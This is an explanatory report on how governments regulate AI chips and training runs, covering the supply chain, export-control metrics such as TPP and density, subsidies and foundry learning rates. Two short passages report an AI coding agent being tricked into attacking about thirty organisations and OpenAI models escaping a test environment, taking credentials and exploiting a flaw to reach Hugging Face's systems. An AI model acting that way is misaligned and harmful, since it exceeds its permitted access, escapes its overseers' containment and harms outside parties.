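# How governments regulate computer chips and AI training as economic activities

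## How chips and AI training fit together, and where law can act

Governments regulate advanced computer chips, and the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models on them, with the tools they use on other industries. They license exports, demand reports, subsidise factories, tax imports and sometimes buy shares in the firms. Most of these measures target compute, the calculating capacity that chips supply for training and running AI models. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. Both also subsidise domestic chip manufacturing.

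An AI chip passes through several industries before it runs a chatbot. Different firms lead each industry, often in different countries, and a government can usually regulate only the firms within its borders or those that depend on its technology.

### From design to data centre

The Blackwell chips that the Californian company Nvidia introduced in 2024 are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first used for video games. AI models work mostly by multiplying large grids of numbers, and a GPU does many of these multiplications at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes GPUs much better suited to AI than ordinary processors.

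Nvidia designs its chips and leaves the manufacturing to others. Its products supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Google and Amazon account for much of the remainder with chips of their own, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. Even these in-house designs have outside help: Broadcom works on Google's, and Marvell and Alchip on Amazon's, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* records. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.)

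A chip factory needs lithography machines to project the circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon, layer by layer. The finest layers call for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Some engineers think a factory could make high-end chips without EUV, but much less efficiently. American and Japanese firms, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, supply much of the other equipment.

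The factory belongs to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). TSMC took 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9% and SMIC of China 5.4%. These shares cover all kinds of chips, including those in televisions. Production of leading AI chips is far more concentrated, with TSMC making almost all of them.

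A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took well over three years to double. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips and places them beside the processor, narrows the gap. Three companies make it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026); the shares are rounded and total 101%. Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. The investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, as 권 (2026) reported in October in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서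 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Whichever leads, the two South Korean companies together hold about four-fifths of the market.

The next step is packaging, which means mounting the processor and its memory on a shared base so that data can move between them quickly. TSMC dominates here too. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC's CoWoS process has no rival at comparable scale or yield.

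The finished chip then goes into a server, and the server into a data centre. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but most data centres do ordinary computing. Ownership of AI chips is a better guide to who has the computing power for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad.

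### Training and inference

A model starts as a vast set of numbers, called weights, with no useful pattern. In training, the chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its prediction of each next word with the actual next word, and adjust the weights slightly to improve later predictions. They repeat this over trillions of words. Inference is running the trained model. When a user sends a question, the chips use the weights, which are now fixed, to compute an answer.

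Training a large AI model takes many chips because it requires far more arithmetic than one chip can do in a reasonable time. This work is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at best about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second at 16-bit precision. At that speed, one H100 would take 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or roughly 3,200 years, to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. No publicly known model had used that much computation when Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024. Twenty thousand H100s would take about two months at full speed, and longer in practice, because real clusters run well below their peak.

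Those 20,000 chips also need fast links. Each chip handles part of the data or the model, and the cluster has to combine the results at every step before it can continue. If the links are slow, expensive chips sit idle. Developers therefore put the chips close together, with special networking, cooling and a large supply of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

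Clusters have grown because developers' demand for compute has risen faster than chips have improved. Sastry and colleagues report that from 2010 to early 2023, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, while the computing power that a dollar buys took two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference by spending more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, some 17 times its capacity two years earlier.

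About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training. Most of that second half, at least in 2024, went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produce finished models. A law that counts only the compute of the final run therefore leaves out most of a laboratory's research computing.

Training is easier to regulate than inference because few organisations can train models at the largest scale. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, by download or by theft, can run it without a regulator noticing, and Sastry and colleagues estimated that a single copy may need only a few dozen chips. They concluded that rules on how people use AI could not prevent the gravest harms alone, and that governments would also need rules on how companies develop it. They argued that compute is the easiest input to development for a government to monitor.

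### Four properties of compute, and how they have held up

Sastry and eighteen co-authors, some at OpenAI and others at universities and policy institutes, compared compute with the other inputs to a model, which are data, algorithms and talent. They rated compute "high" on four properties that make regulation feasible, and rated no other input high on any of them. Their argument has shaped much of the debate since.

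Compute is detectable, because a large cluster fills an industrial building and needs planning permits and a large power supply. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can unplug it and two users cannot have its full capacity at once. Data and algorithms, by contrast, spread by copying, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is also quantifiable, since officials can count chips and look up their speed, while nobody has a comparable measure for the talent of a research team. Finally, compute comes from few suppliers.

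Quantifiability has held up least well, though the chips themselves can still be counted, more or less. Epoch AI converts every model of chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million. The resulting total is workable but rough. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the estimates' uncertainty ranges mostly span a factor of two, and real performance can differ from the specification. For the end of 2025, Stanford HAI gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives roughly 20 million sold and perhaps 16 million in operation.

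A bigger problem is that training compute has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Regulators use it because they cannot easily measure capability in advance. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (weights) than xAI's Grok 4, matches it on several benchmarks, which Stanford HAI attributes to careful pruning and selection of the training data. This one case doesn't invalidate compute thresholds, because parameter count is different from training compute and the result covers only some benchmarks. It does mean that, each year, a fixed threshold catches less of what its drafters meant it to cover. Regulators also rely on compute figures reported by developers, and neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical check on them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

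Only small AI data centres have become harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites can reliably detect those above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Of the world's roughly 20.2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to an owner but has located the buildings housing only 15%. It searched only for large sites, so a government with inspectors and access to electricity records could locate more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of any control system to fail, as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. Ansari adds that developers could also avoid detection through distributed training, which splits a run among several sites or cloud providers so that no single one looks suspicious.

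Chips in a locked building are still excludable, but access is harder to control when chips are in transit or used over a network. Researchers cited by Epoch AI estimate that smugglers and grey-market dealers brought over 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips into China in 2024, far short of the millions needed to close the gap with American firms. A company can also rent chips remotely in another country. The owner can cut off such a customer, but first has to know who the customer is. A supplier can deny buyers only its own chips, and they may be able to buy from a competitor instead. During 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least as measured by rated speed.

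The evidence on concentration is mixed. Chip design has become somewhat less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90%, and it now has about 60% of all AI compute, though part of that drop comes from counting Google's and Amazon's chips, which are not GPUs. In manufacturing, Intel and Samsung both had chips made with the newest "2-nanometre" processes on the market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). SMIC's revenue rose 20% in a single quarter, but TrendForce attributes this to consumer electronics, supporting chips for AI and networking, and a memory shortage, none of which makes SMIC a rival source of top AI processors. EUV machines still come from one company and HBM from three, and the ownership of chips has become more concentrated. Ansari warns that the window in which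 such concentration makes controls practical is narrowing. That may prove right, but up to late 2026 it has narrowed much less in fabrication than in design.

### What it means to regulate an economic activity

Governments regulate an economic activity by changing the terms on which firms may do it. A licence requirement makes an act unlawful unless the government has permitted it in advance. A reporting duty lets a firm act as long as it tells the government. For example, the US executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of very large training runs, until a new administration revoked the order in January 2025. Standards prescribe how a firm must do something, such as test a model or secure its weights.

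Other tools work through money. Taxes and tariffs make an activity more expensive, and subsidies make it cheaper. A government that takes shares in a company gains a claim on its profits and perhaps a voice in its decisions. A government that buys from a company can write conditions into the contract that it has no power to impose by law.

These tools depend on different properties of compute. An export licence works best where a few suppliers control access, and a reporting duty needs a quantity to report. A subsidy requires neither, which may be one reason so many governments start with subsidies. Each tool also has side effects. Critics warn that licences for large-scale training could shut out small competitors and let big firms capture the regulator, a risk Sastry and colleagues had already described. A government that pays for outside researchers' time on commercial clouds gets quick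 results but also strengthens the largest cloud companies.

The table matches each step of the chain to the instruments that governments have used or proposed there.

| Step | Leading firms | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon (US); Huawei (China) | Export licences for chips and design software; charges on chip sales |
| Chipmaking equipment | ASML (Netherlands); US and Japanese firms | Export licences, some of which depend on what the buyer will make |
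| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | Subsidies; state shareholdings; tariffs; limits on investment |
| Memory and packaging | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US); TSMC | Export licences; subsidies; tariffs |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle (US) | Identity checks on customers; limits on remote access; publicly funded computing centres |
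| Training | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | Reporting and safety duties above a compute threshold |
| Services to users | The same developers, and firms that build on their models | Incident reports; standards; conditions in public contracts |

Google appears in four of these rows because it designs chips, owns data centres, trains models and sells the results. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, so a rule that binds chip owners affects them only through the companies they rent from.

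## Why governments intervene in chips and AI training

Governments give four main reasons for intervening in chips and AI training. They want to keep military and intelligence capability from rivals, secure their own supply of chips, bring income and know-how to their economies, and limit the harm an AI developer's work may do to others.

Governments most often give economic reasons for intervening in chips. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) collected 58 semiconductor policies from 17 countries, dated 2010 to 2022, and labelled the goals of each, allowing more than one per policy. Economic growth and development appeared in 38 policies, international competitiveness in 23, resilience in 10 and national security in 6. The collection probably understates how much security matters now, because most of its policies are subsidies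 and it ends just as the United States was beginning its broad controls on AI chips.

### Denying rivals military and intelligence capability

A cluster that trains a chatbot can also train a model to pick out targets in satellite images, so a government that fears a rival's army may try to limit that army's computing power. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted AI chips in October 2022, it said China was using such chips to build advanced weapons and to make military planning faster and more accurate.

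More recently, governments have begun to worry about the use of AI for espionage. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The case is better evidence for the worry about espionage than for chip controls, because the attackers used an American company's model over the internet, which limits on chip exports would not have prevented.

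Critics object that a rival denied a technology learns to manage without it. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) measured how often developers copied public code for language models to work on it. Around major US policy events, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per repository for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The gap was widest around controls on computing power. This is a correlation, and China's government was already promoting open-source software before the 2022 controls.

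Supporters of the controls can reply that copying code does not provide chips, and Chinese companies own only a small share of those. Denying chips to a rival works if the rival ends up less capable than it would otherwise have been, even if it also becomes more self-reliant. The argument is hard to settle because nobody can observe how capable the rival would otherwise have been.

### Weaponized interdependence

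A country can deny others a product only if it controls a part of the supply chain that they cannot easily avoid. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named the use of such a position "weaponized interdependence". In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), they treat the world economy as a set of networks in which some points, or hubs, have far more connections than the rest. Hubs grow for commercial reasons. Large operators have lower costs, newcomers join the service that everyone already uses, and the busiest firms learn the most. A state with legal authority over a hub can then use it to gain a bargaining advantage (Drezner, 2020, *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*).

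The hub lets the state collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can watch every inmate. The state can also cut others off from the hub or penalise them for using it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based service that carries payment messages between banks. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries relied on it. When the United States and its European allies agreed, they could obtain its records and exclude a country's banks.

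A state can use a hub on its territory only if it has laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. The United States could compel American internet companies to hand over foreigners' data, but it had no comparable laws or agencies for making them cut other countries off. Some markets have no hub. Oil, for example, has so many sellers that no single state controls access to it.

Farrell and Newman studied finance and the internet, and mentioned chips only in passing. Their account of how states cut rivals off from networks fits the chip industry well, since so few firms make the most advanced chipmaking machines, processors and memory. But most of these firms are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, so the United States needs either their governments' help or a legal claim over foreign goods made with American technology. Monitoring chips is also harder than monitoring payments,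 because payment messages go through SWIFT, while a chip never returns to the foundry. A government can learn how people use chips only by requiring exporters, buyers or cloud companies to report it.

When a state uses its power to cut others off from a network, it also weakens that power. Firms and states stay in a network while they gain more than they lose, and a state that has been cut off, or fears it will be, has a reason to pay for an alternative. Farrell and Newman give the example of ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that the United States barred from buying American parts in 2018. They write that the ban appears to have prompted China's government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. The ban probably sped up an effort that was already under way, since Goldberg and colleagues date China's $47 billion national chip fund, known as the "Big Fund", to 2014 and found resilience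 among the goals of Chinese chip policy in the early 2010s.

Allies can react in the same way, and their reaction may matter more because they control hubs of their own. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that these countries now have a security reason to build their own AI. They doubt that many can build frontier models, where costs rise by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year and two countries control about 90% of the computing power.

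### Securing supply against war, blockade or shortage

A country's chip supply is at risk when another country controls a chokepoint or when the factories it relies on are in a dangerous place. TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims and could blockade. Bown and Wang (2024) trace current concern about the industry to the concentration of production in parts of East Asia and the rise of China's own chipmakers.

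In 2021, a chip shortage unrelated to any war stopped car plants around the world. Carmakers had cut their chip orders early in the pandemic, and when demand for cars recovered, the foundries were busy with orders for computers and other electronics. The missing parts were often cheap and technically old. Governments were already acting on the fear of such disruptions. In 2020, Japan set up a $3.5 billion "Program for Promoting Investment to Strengthen Supply Chains".

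The main protection against a blockade is manufacturing capacity outside the blockaded area. Stocks and spare capacity help more in a shortage, but only if they are for the right kind of chip. For example, a new plant for the most advanced processors would have done little for carmakers during the 2021 shortage.

Economists' main objection to subsidizing chip factories as protection against supply disruptions is the cost. Production became concentrated because a few firms do it best, so a government that pays for a second factory elsewhere may be moving output to a less efficient producer. Goldberg and colleagues reply that choices that are efficient for each firm can still leave the world too reliant on a few of them. A stoppage at TSMC would harm thousands of companies that have no say in where it builds, and TSMC has little reason to consider their losses. On this view, a subsidy is like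 insurance and is worth paying for even in years without a stoppage.

A domestic chip factory protects a country from supply disruptions less than it seems to, because it still needs Dutch machines and, for AI chips, memory that comes mostly from South Korea. Goldberg warned in a 2025 talk, summarised by Princeton University (2025), that a policy aimed at one link of a global production chain can have complex and unintended effects elsewhere.

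### Winning income, jobs and know-how

Many governments want a larger share of a valuable industry. India, which had no established chip industry, announced a $17.5 billion programme in 2021 to create one. Some policymakers also argue that chip factories encourage people to acquire skills. Goldberg and colleagues are unsure whether the factories or the skills came first, since Taiwan invested heavily in education before its chip industry grew.

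The more distinctive economic argument is based on learning by doing, where a factory's costs fall as it gains experience. A new production process spoils many chips at first. One contract with TSMC required only 65% of the chips cut from the first 300 silicon discs, or wafers, to work. As engineers find and remove the causes of defects, each working chip costs less to make. A newcomer therefore starts with higher costs than an established rival and may never catch up without help. A subsidy lets it sell more cheaply, so it produces more, gains experience sooner and has lower costs the following year.

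That still does not prove that a subsidy is worthwhile, because a company that keeps all the benefit of its own experience has good reason to pay for that experience itself, by accepting low prices early on. Chip companies have long done this. In an interview quoted in *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg 2025), TSMC founder Morris Chang recalls that the integrated-circuit business he ran in the 1960s cut prices every quarter, even when the market did not require it.

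The case for public money is stronger when other firms benefit from one firm's experience, because that firm is not paid for what the others gain. If the other firms are foreign, however, taxpayers are partly paying to lower their costs, which weakens the case.

### How much foundries learn from one another

Goldberg and her co-authors measured this with a survey by the Global Semiconductor Alliance, an industry body. Each quarter, firms that design chips but do not make them reported how many wafers they bought, what they paid for them and which country the foundry was in. The February 2026 version of the study uses 17,089 responses from 2004 to 2019, covering about a fifth of all wafers made for such firms. The data exclude memory chips and end before the AI chip boom.

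The survey records prices, so the economists had to infer costs. They estimated how readily buyers switch when prices rise, which indicates how far above its costs a foundry can charge, and they allowed for foundries that accept thin margins now to gain experience. They then related costs to experience, after accounting for wages, wafer quality, the type of technology and the quarter. In their model, cost is proportional to H<sup>γ</sup>, where γ is negative and H, the stock of experience, is

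H = 1 + A + αB + μC

Here A is the foundry's own past output of the technology, B its past output of other technologies, and C the past output of the same technology in other countries. They estimated γ at −0.36, α at 0.18 and μ at 0.14. Doubling H multiplies cost by 2<sup>−0.36</sup>, or about 0.78, which is a learning rate of 22%. A foundry learns about seven times as much from making one more wafer itself as from one more wafer made abroad. But foreign foundries together have often made more than seven times as many wafers, so their combined experience probably matters more than the foundry's own.

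The estimates have changed a lot since the first version (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024). The table gives the learning rate under three assumptions about which experience counts.

| Version | Survey years | Same technology, same foundry | Plus the foundry's other technologies | Plus foundries abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 2004–2014 | 3.37% | 4.7% | about 8% |
| October 2025 | 2004–2019 | 10% | 12% | 44% |
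| February 2026 | 2004–2019 | 4.49% | 12.42% | 22.32% |

In 2024 the economists described learning as smaller than the industry commonly believed, but by 2026 their estimate was in line with that belief. The 44% estimate in the October 2025 slides had a 95% confidence interval of 21 to 60%, and the latest estimate has one of about 16 to 28%. In all three versions, including foreign experience raises the learning rate by at least two-thirds, so cross-border spillovers seem much more certain than the size of the learning effect.

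The evidence for knowledge spillovers between countries rests on one pattern in prices. Latecomers such as China entered the market for a given technology at lower prices than the pioneers, Taiwan and Japan, had charged. In their model, economists attribute part of this difference to lessons from the pioneers. Temporary subsidies for new production could produce the same pattern. The economists cannot rule this out for China, but they found the pattern in every follower country they examined. They do not know how the knowledge spreads, but they suspect it passes through customers and equipment makers such as ASML, which work with foundries in several countries.

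To estimate subsidies, the economists looked at cost differences between countries that the model could not explain. These unexplained differences made production 6 to 7% cheaper in Japan, South Korea, China and Singapore than in Taiwan, and 4 to 5% cheaper in Europe and the United States. The economists interpret these gaps as subsidies, though the gaps would also include the effects of anything else the model omits, such as cheap land. Their count of announced spending gives a similar picture. From 2010 to 2022, South Korea committed $51 for every $1,000 of average annual GDP, and China committed $42. The Chinese figure is rough because it relies on a market-research firm's estimate of provincial spending, and the economists do not know how the firm produced it. With that caveat, they conclude that China's support is large but not exceptional for an economy of its size.

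Critics of chip subsidies fear a race in which each country pays to take business from the others and all end up poorer. NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* notes that this concern grew as other countries introduced subsidies like those in the US CHIPS Act of 2022. But spillovers from one country's subsidy can lower costs elsewhere, so a race could in principle raise world output. Goldberg and colleagues planned to simulate a race between two countries but had not reported results by February 2026, so that possibility remains theoretical.

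In their history of the industry, they found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Goldberg (2024) used this to explain why chip policy succeeded in Taiwan and South Korea but not in China. Goldberg also discussed TSMC's plant in Arizona, which combines American subsidies with Taiwanese experience and was reportedly on schedule at the time. Export controls are meant to keep China from combining its own subsidies with foreign technology in the same way. To the extent that they work, they also reduce the benefit that the rest of the world gets from Chinese subsidies.

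### Limiting harm to others

A developer keeps the revenue from its models, but outsiders bear some of the harm if something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had broken out of what it believed was an isolated test environment. The models, which were running with reduced safeguards, obtained login credentials, exploited an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face, which therefore bore part of the risk of OpenAI's test.

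Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, and it is a standard reason to regulate. This reasoning underlies the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models because those models may pose "systemic risk". The Act's definition covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely as other firms build on a model.

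Woodward and Rogoyski regard the Hugging Face incident as a failure of containment. They argue that officials pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models and too little to how people run them. They add that developers have a commercial motive to advertise how dangerous their products are. These are good reasons to doubt rules based only on a model's size or release, but weaker reasons to oppose regulating developers, since the incident happened during a developer's own testing, where a duty to isolate dangerous tests would have applied.

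### Different targets and different tests

A policy can serve one of these aims while failing another. A reserve factory that loses money every year may be a good defence against a blockade but do little to enrich a region. Selling chips to a rival brings in income but also adds to the rival's computing power.

| Reason | What the government acts on | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Denying capability | A rival's access to chips, equipment and models | The rival's forces and spies can do less than they otherwise could |
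| Securing supply | Where factories are, and how much spare capacity and stock exist | Chips keep arriving through a war, blockade or shortage |
| Winning income and know-how | Domestic firms' costs and output | The gains exceed the public cost, and firms survive once support ends |
| Limiting harm | Developers' conduct, including that of domestic firms | Accidents and misuse become rarer and less severe |

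Governments often have several reasons for a single measure. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar AI chips to China, and began to judge each application individually. In the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, it cited the need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority" and the security benefits of leading in AI. BIS said the main direct benefit was better national security, even though the change allows sales that it would previously have been expected to refuse.

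The conditions on these sales also reflect other concerns. Exporters must show that the sales will not delay American customers' orders or take foundry capacity from them, which protects domestic supply. Buyers must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and applicants must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. This gives BIS information as well as the power to refuse, much as Farrell and Newman's theory would suggest.

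BIS said the conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's capabilities or supply. This is a looser test than strict denial, under which every H200 sold to China is a loss. BIS did not give income as a reason, although Nvidia earns money from each sale. Some advocates of selling add a strategic argument, that Chinese developers who can buy American chips have less reason to help build a replacement. Strict denial would rule out the sales this argument depends on, so two officials could both cite national security and reach opposite decisions on the same licence application.

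## How rules measure a chip and a training run

The January 2026 policy on sales to China covers Nvidia's H200 but not its faster Blackwell chips. BIS set the limit using two numbers, one for how fast a chip calculates and one for how fast it reads its memory. Laws on AI developers use a third, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Engineers can calculate these numbers from a data sheet or training plan before a chip ships or a run starts, which is much of their appeal to regulators.

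### Measuring a chip

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and b is the bit length of the numbers it works on. The exporter adds up the result over all the processing units on the chip. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and multiplying grids of numbers consists mostly of these operations. The formula includes the 2 because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately. So 2 × M is the operations per second on the data sheet, in trillions, and TPP is that figure times the bit length.

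Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the server version of the H100. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. BIS counts only the speed without the shortcut, which is half as much:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but its TPP is the same because the formula multiplies speed by bit length. Without bit length in the formula, the chip's rating would double if its maker quoted the 8-bit speed instead of the 16-bit speed. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

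The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but its memory is faster and larger. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, can perform 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, or 15% of the H100's. But it reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes (GB) a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100.

Memory bandwidth matters most in inference. To write each new token (a word or part of one) for a single user, a chip has to read every weight that the model uses. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, an H100 can read all 70 GB about 48 times a second, so it can write at most 48 tokens a second. An H20 could reach 57. Operators usually serve many users at once, so each reading of the weights produces tokens for all of them, and arithmetic again limits speed. The H20 is therefore not the better chip overall, but it is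 much closer to an H100 in inference than in TPP. In training, a chip does far more arithmetic on each weight it reads, so TPP is the better guide.

BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19.4. Without this measure, a buyer could assemble a powerful system from many small, efficient chips that each fall below the TPP limit. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a maker can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors.

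### Limits and the chips designed to fit under them

Under the first rule, set in October 2022, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it both had what BIS now calls a TPP of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB a second or more. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of the time, was just over the TPP threshold and exactly at the data-rate threshold.

Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB a second, and then the H800, an H100 with the same change. Both chips kept their full arithmetic speed. Slow links are a nuisance in a large cluster, but good engineers can work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

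In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed from the test and added performance density. Nvidia then produced the H20, which uses a full-size H100 die with most of the arithmetic capacity disabled. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 both fall just below the new limits. Nvidia left the links at full speed and gave the chip fast memory. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 too, because of its memory and link bandwidth.

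| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 900 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 |

Nvidia complied with each rule by cutting only what BIS measured. The H800, designed to meet the 2022 limits, was nearly as useful as an H100 for training. The H20, designed to meet the 2023 limits, has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic performance, so the 2023 limits restricted training in a way that the 2022 limits had not.

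The January 2026 policy is the first of these general limits to include memory bandwidth. The Federal Register notice allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB a second. (DRAM is the type of memory that HBM is made from.) These limits seem to be based on particular products. AMD's MI325X, which the notice gives as an example alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB a second. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 is well over both limits, with a TPP of roughly 36,000 and a bandwidth of roughly 8,000 GB a second.

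| Limit | A chip is over it with | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 or more, and links of 600 GB/s or more | Over | Over | Under |
| October 2023, upper tier | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Over | Over | Under |
| October 2023, lower tier | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and density from 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to 5.92 | In upper tier | In upper tier | Under |
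| January 2026, case-by-case review | TPP of 21,000 or more, or memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s or more | Under | Under | Under |

The older limits still apply alongside the 2026 one. An H200 needs a licence because it exceeds the 4,800 limit, and BIS uses the newer numbers only to decide how to review the application.

BIS wrote the 2026 definitions with redesigns in mind. Memory bandwidth includes ordinary graphics memory as well as HBM, and an exporter must count every connection to memory either as memory bandwidth or as part of the chip's links. The exporter must also explain any change in a product's specifications since its launch. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale then tests a sample from each shipment. BIS also uses TPP to set a quota, under which the total TPP of a product sold to China may not exceed half the total sold to American customers.

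### Measuring a training run

For a training run the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from how training works. To predict one token, the chips multiply each weight by a number and add the result to a total, which takes 2 FLOP per weight. They then work backwards through the model to find out how each weight contributed to the error, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction did, or another 4 FLOP.

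Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

which is also the figure Meta gives.

An investigator who doesn't know the size of a model or its data can estimate training compute from the hardware. The estimate multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the cluster achieves in practice. Utilisation is often around 40%. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours for the same model, which at 40% utilisation comes to 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 16% more than the other method gives. A difference of that size matters only for models close to a threshold.

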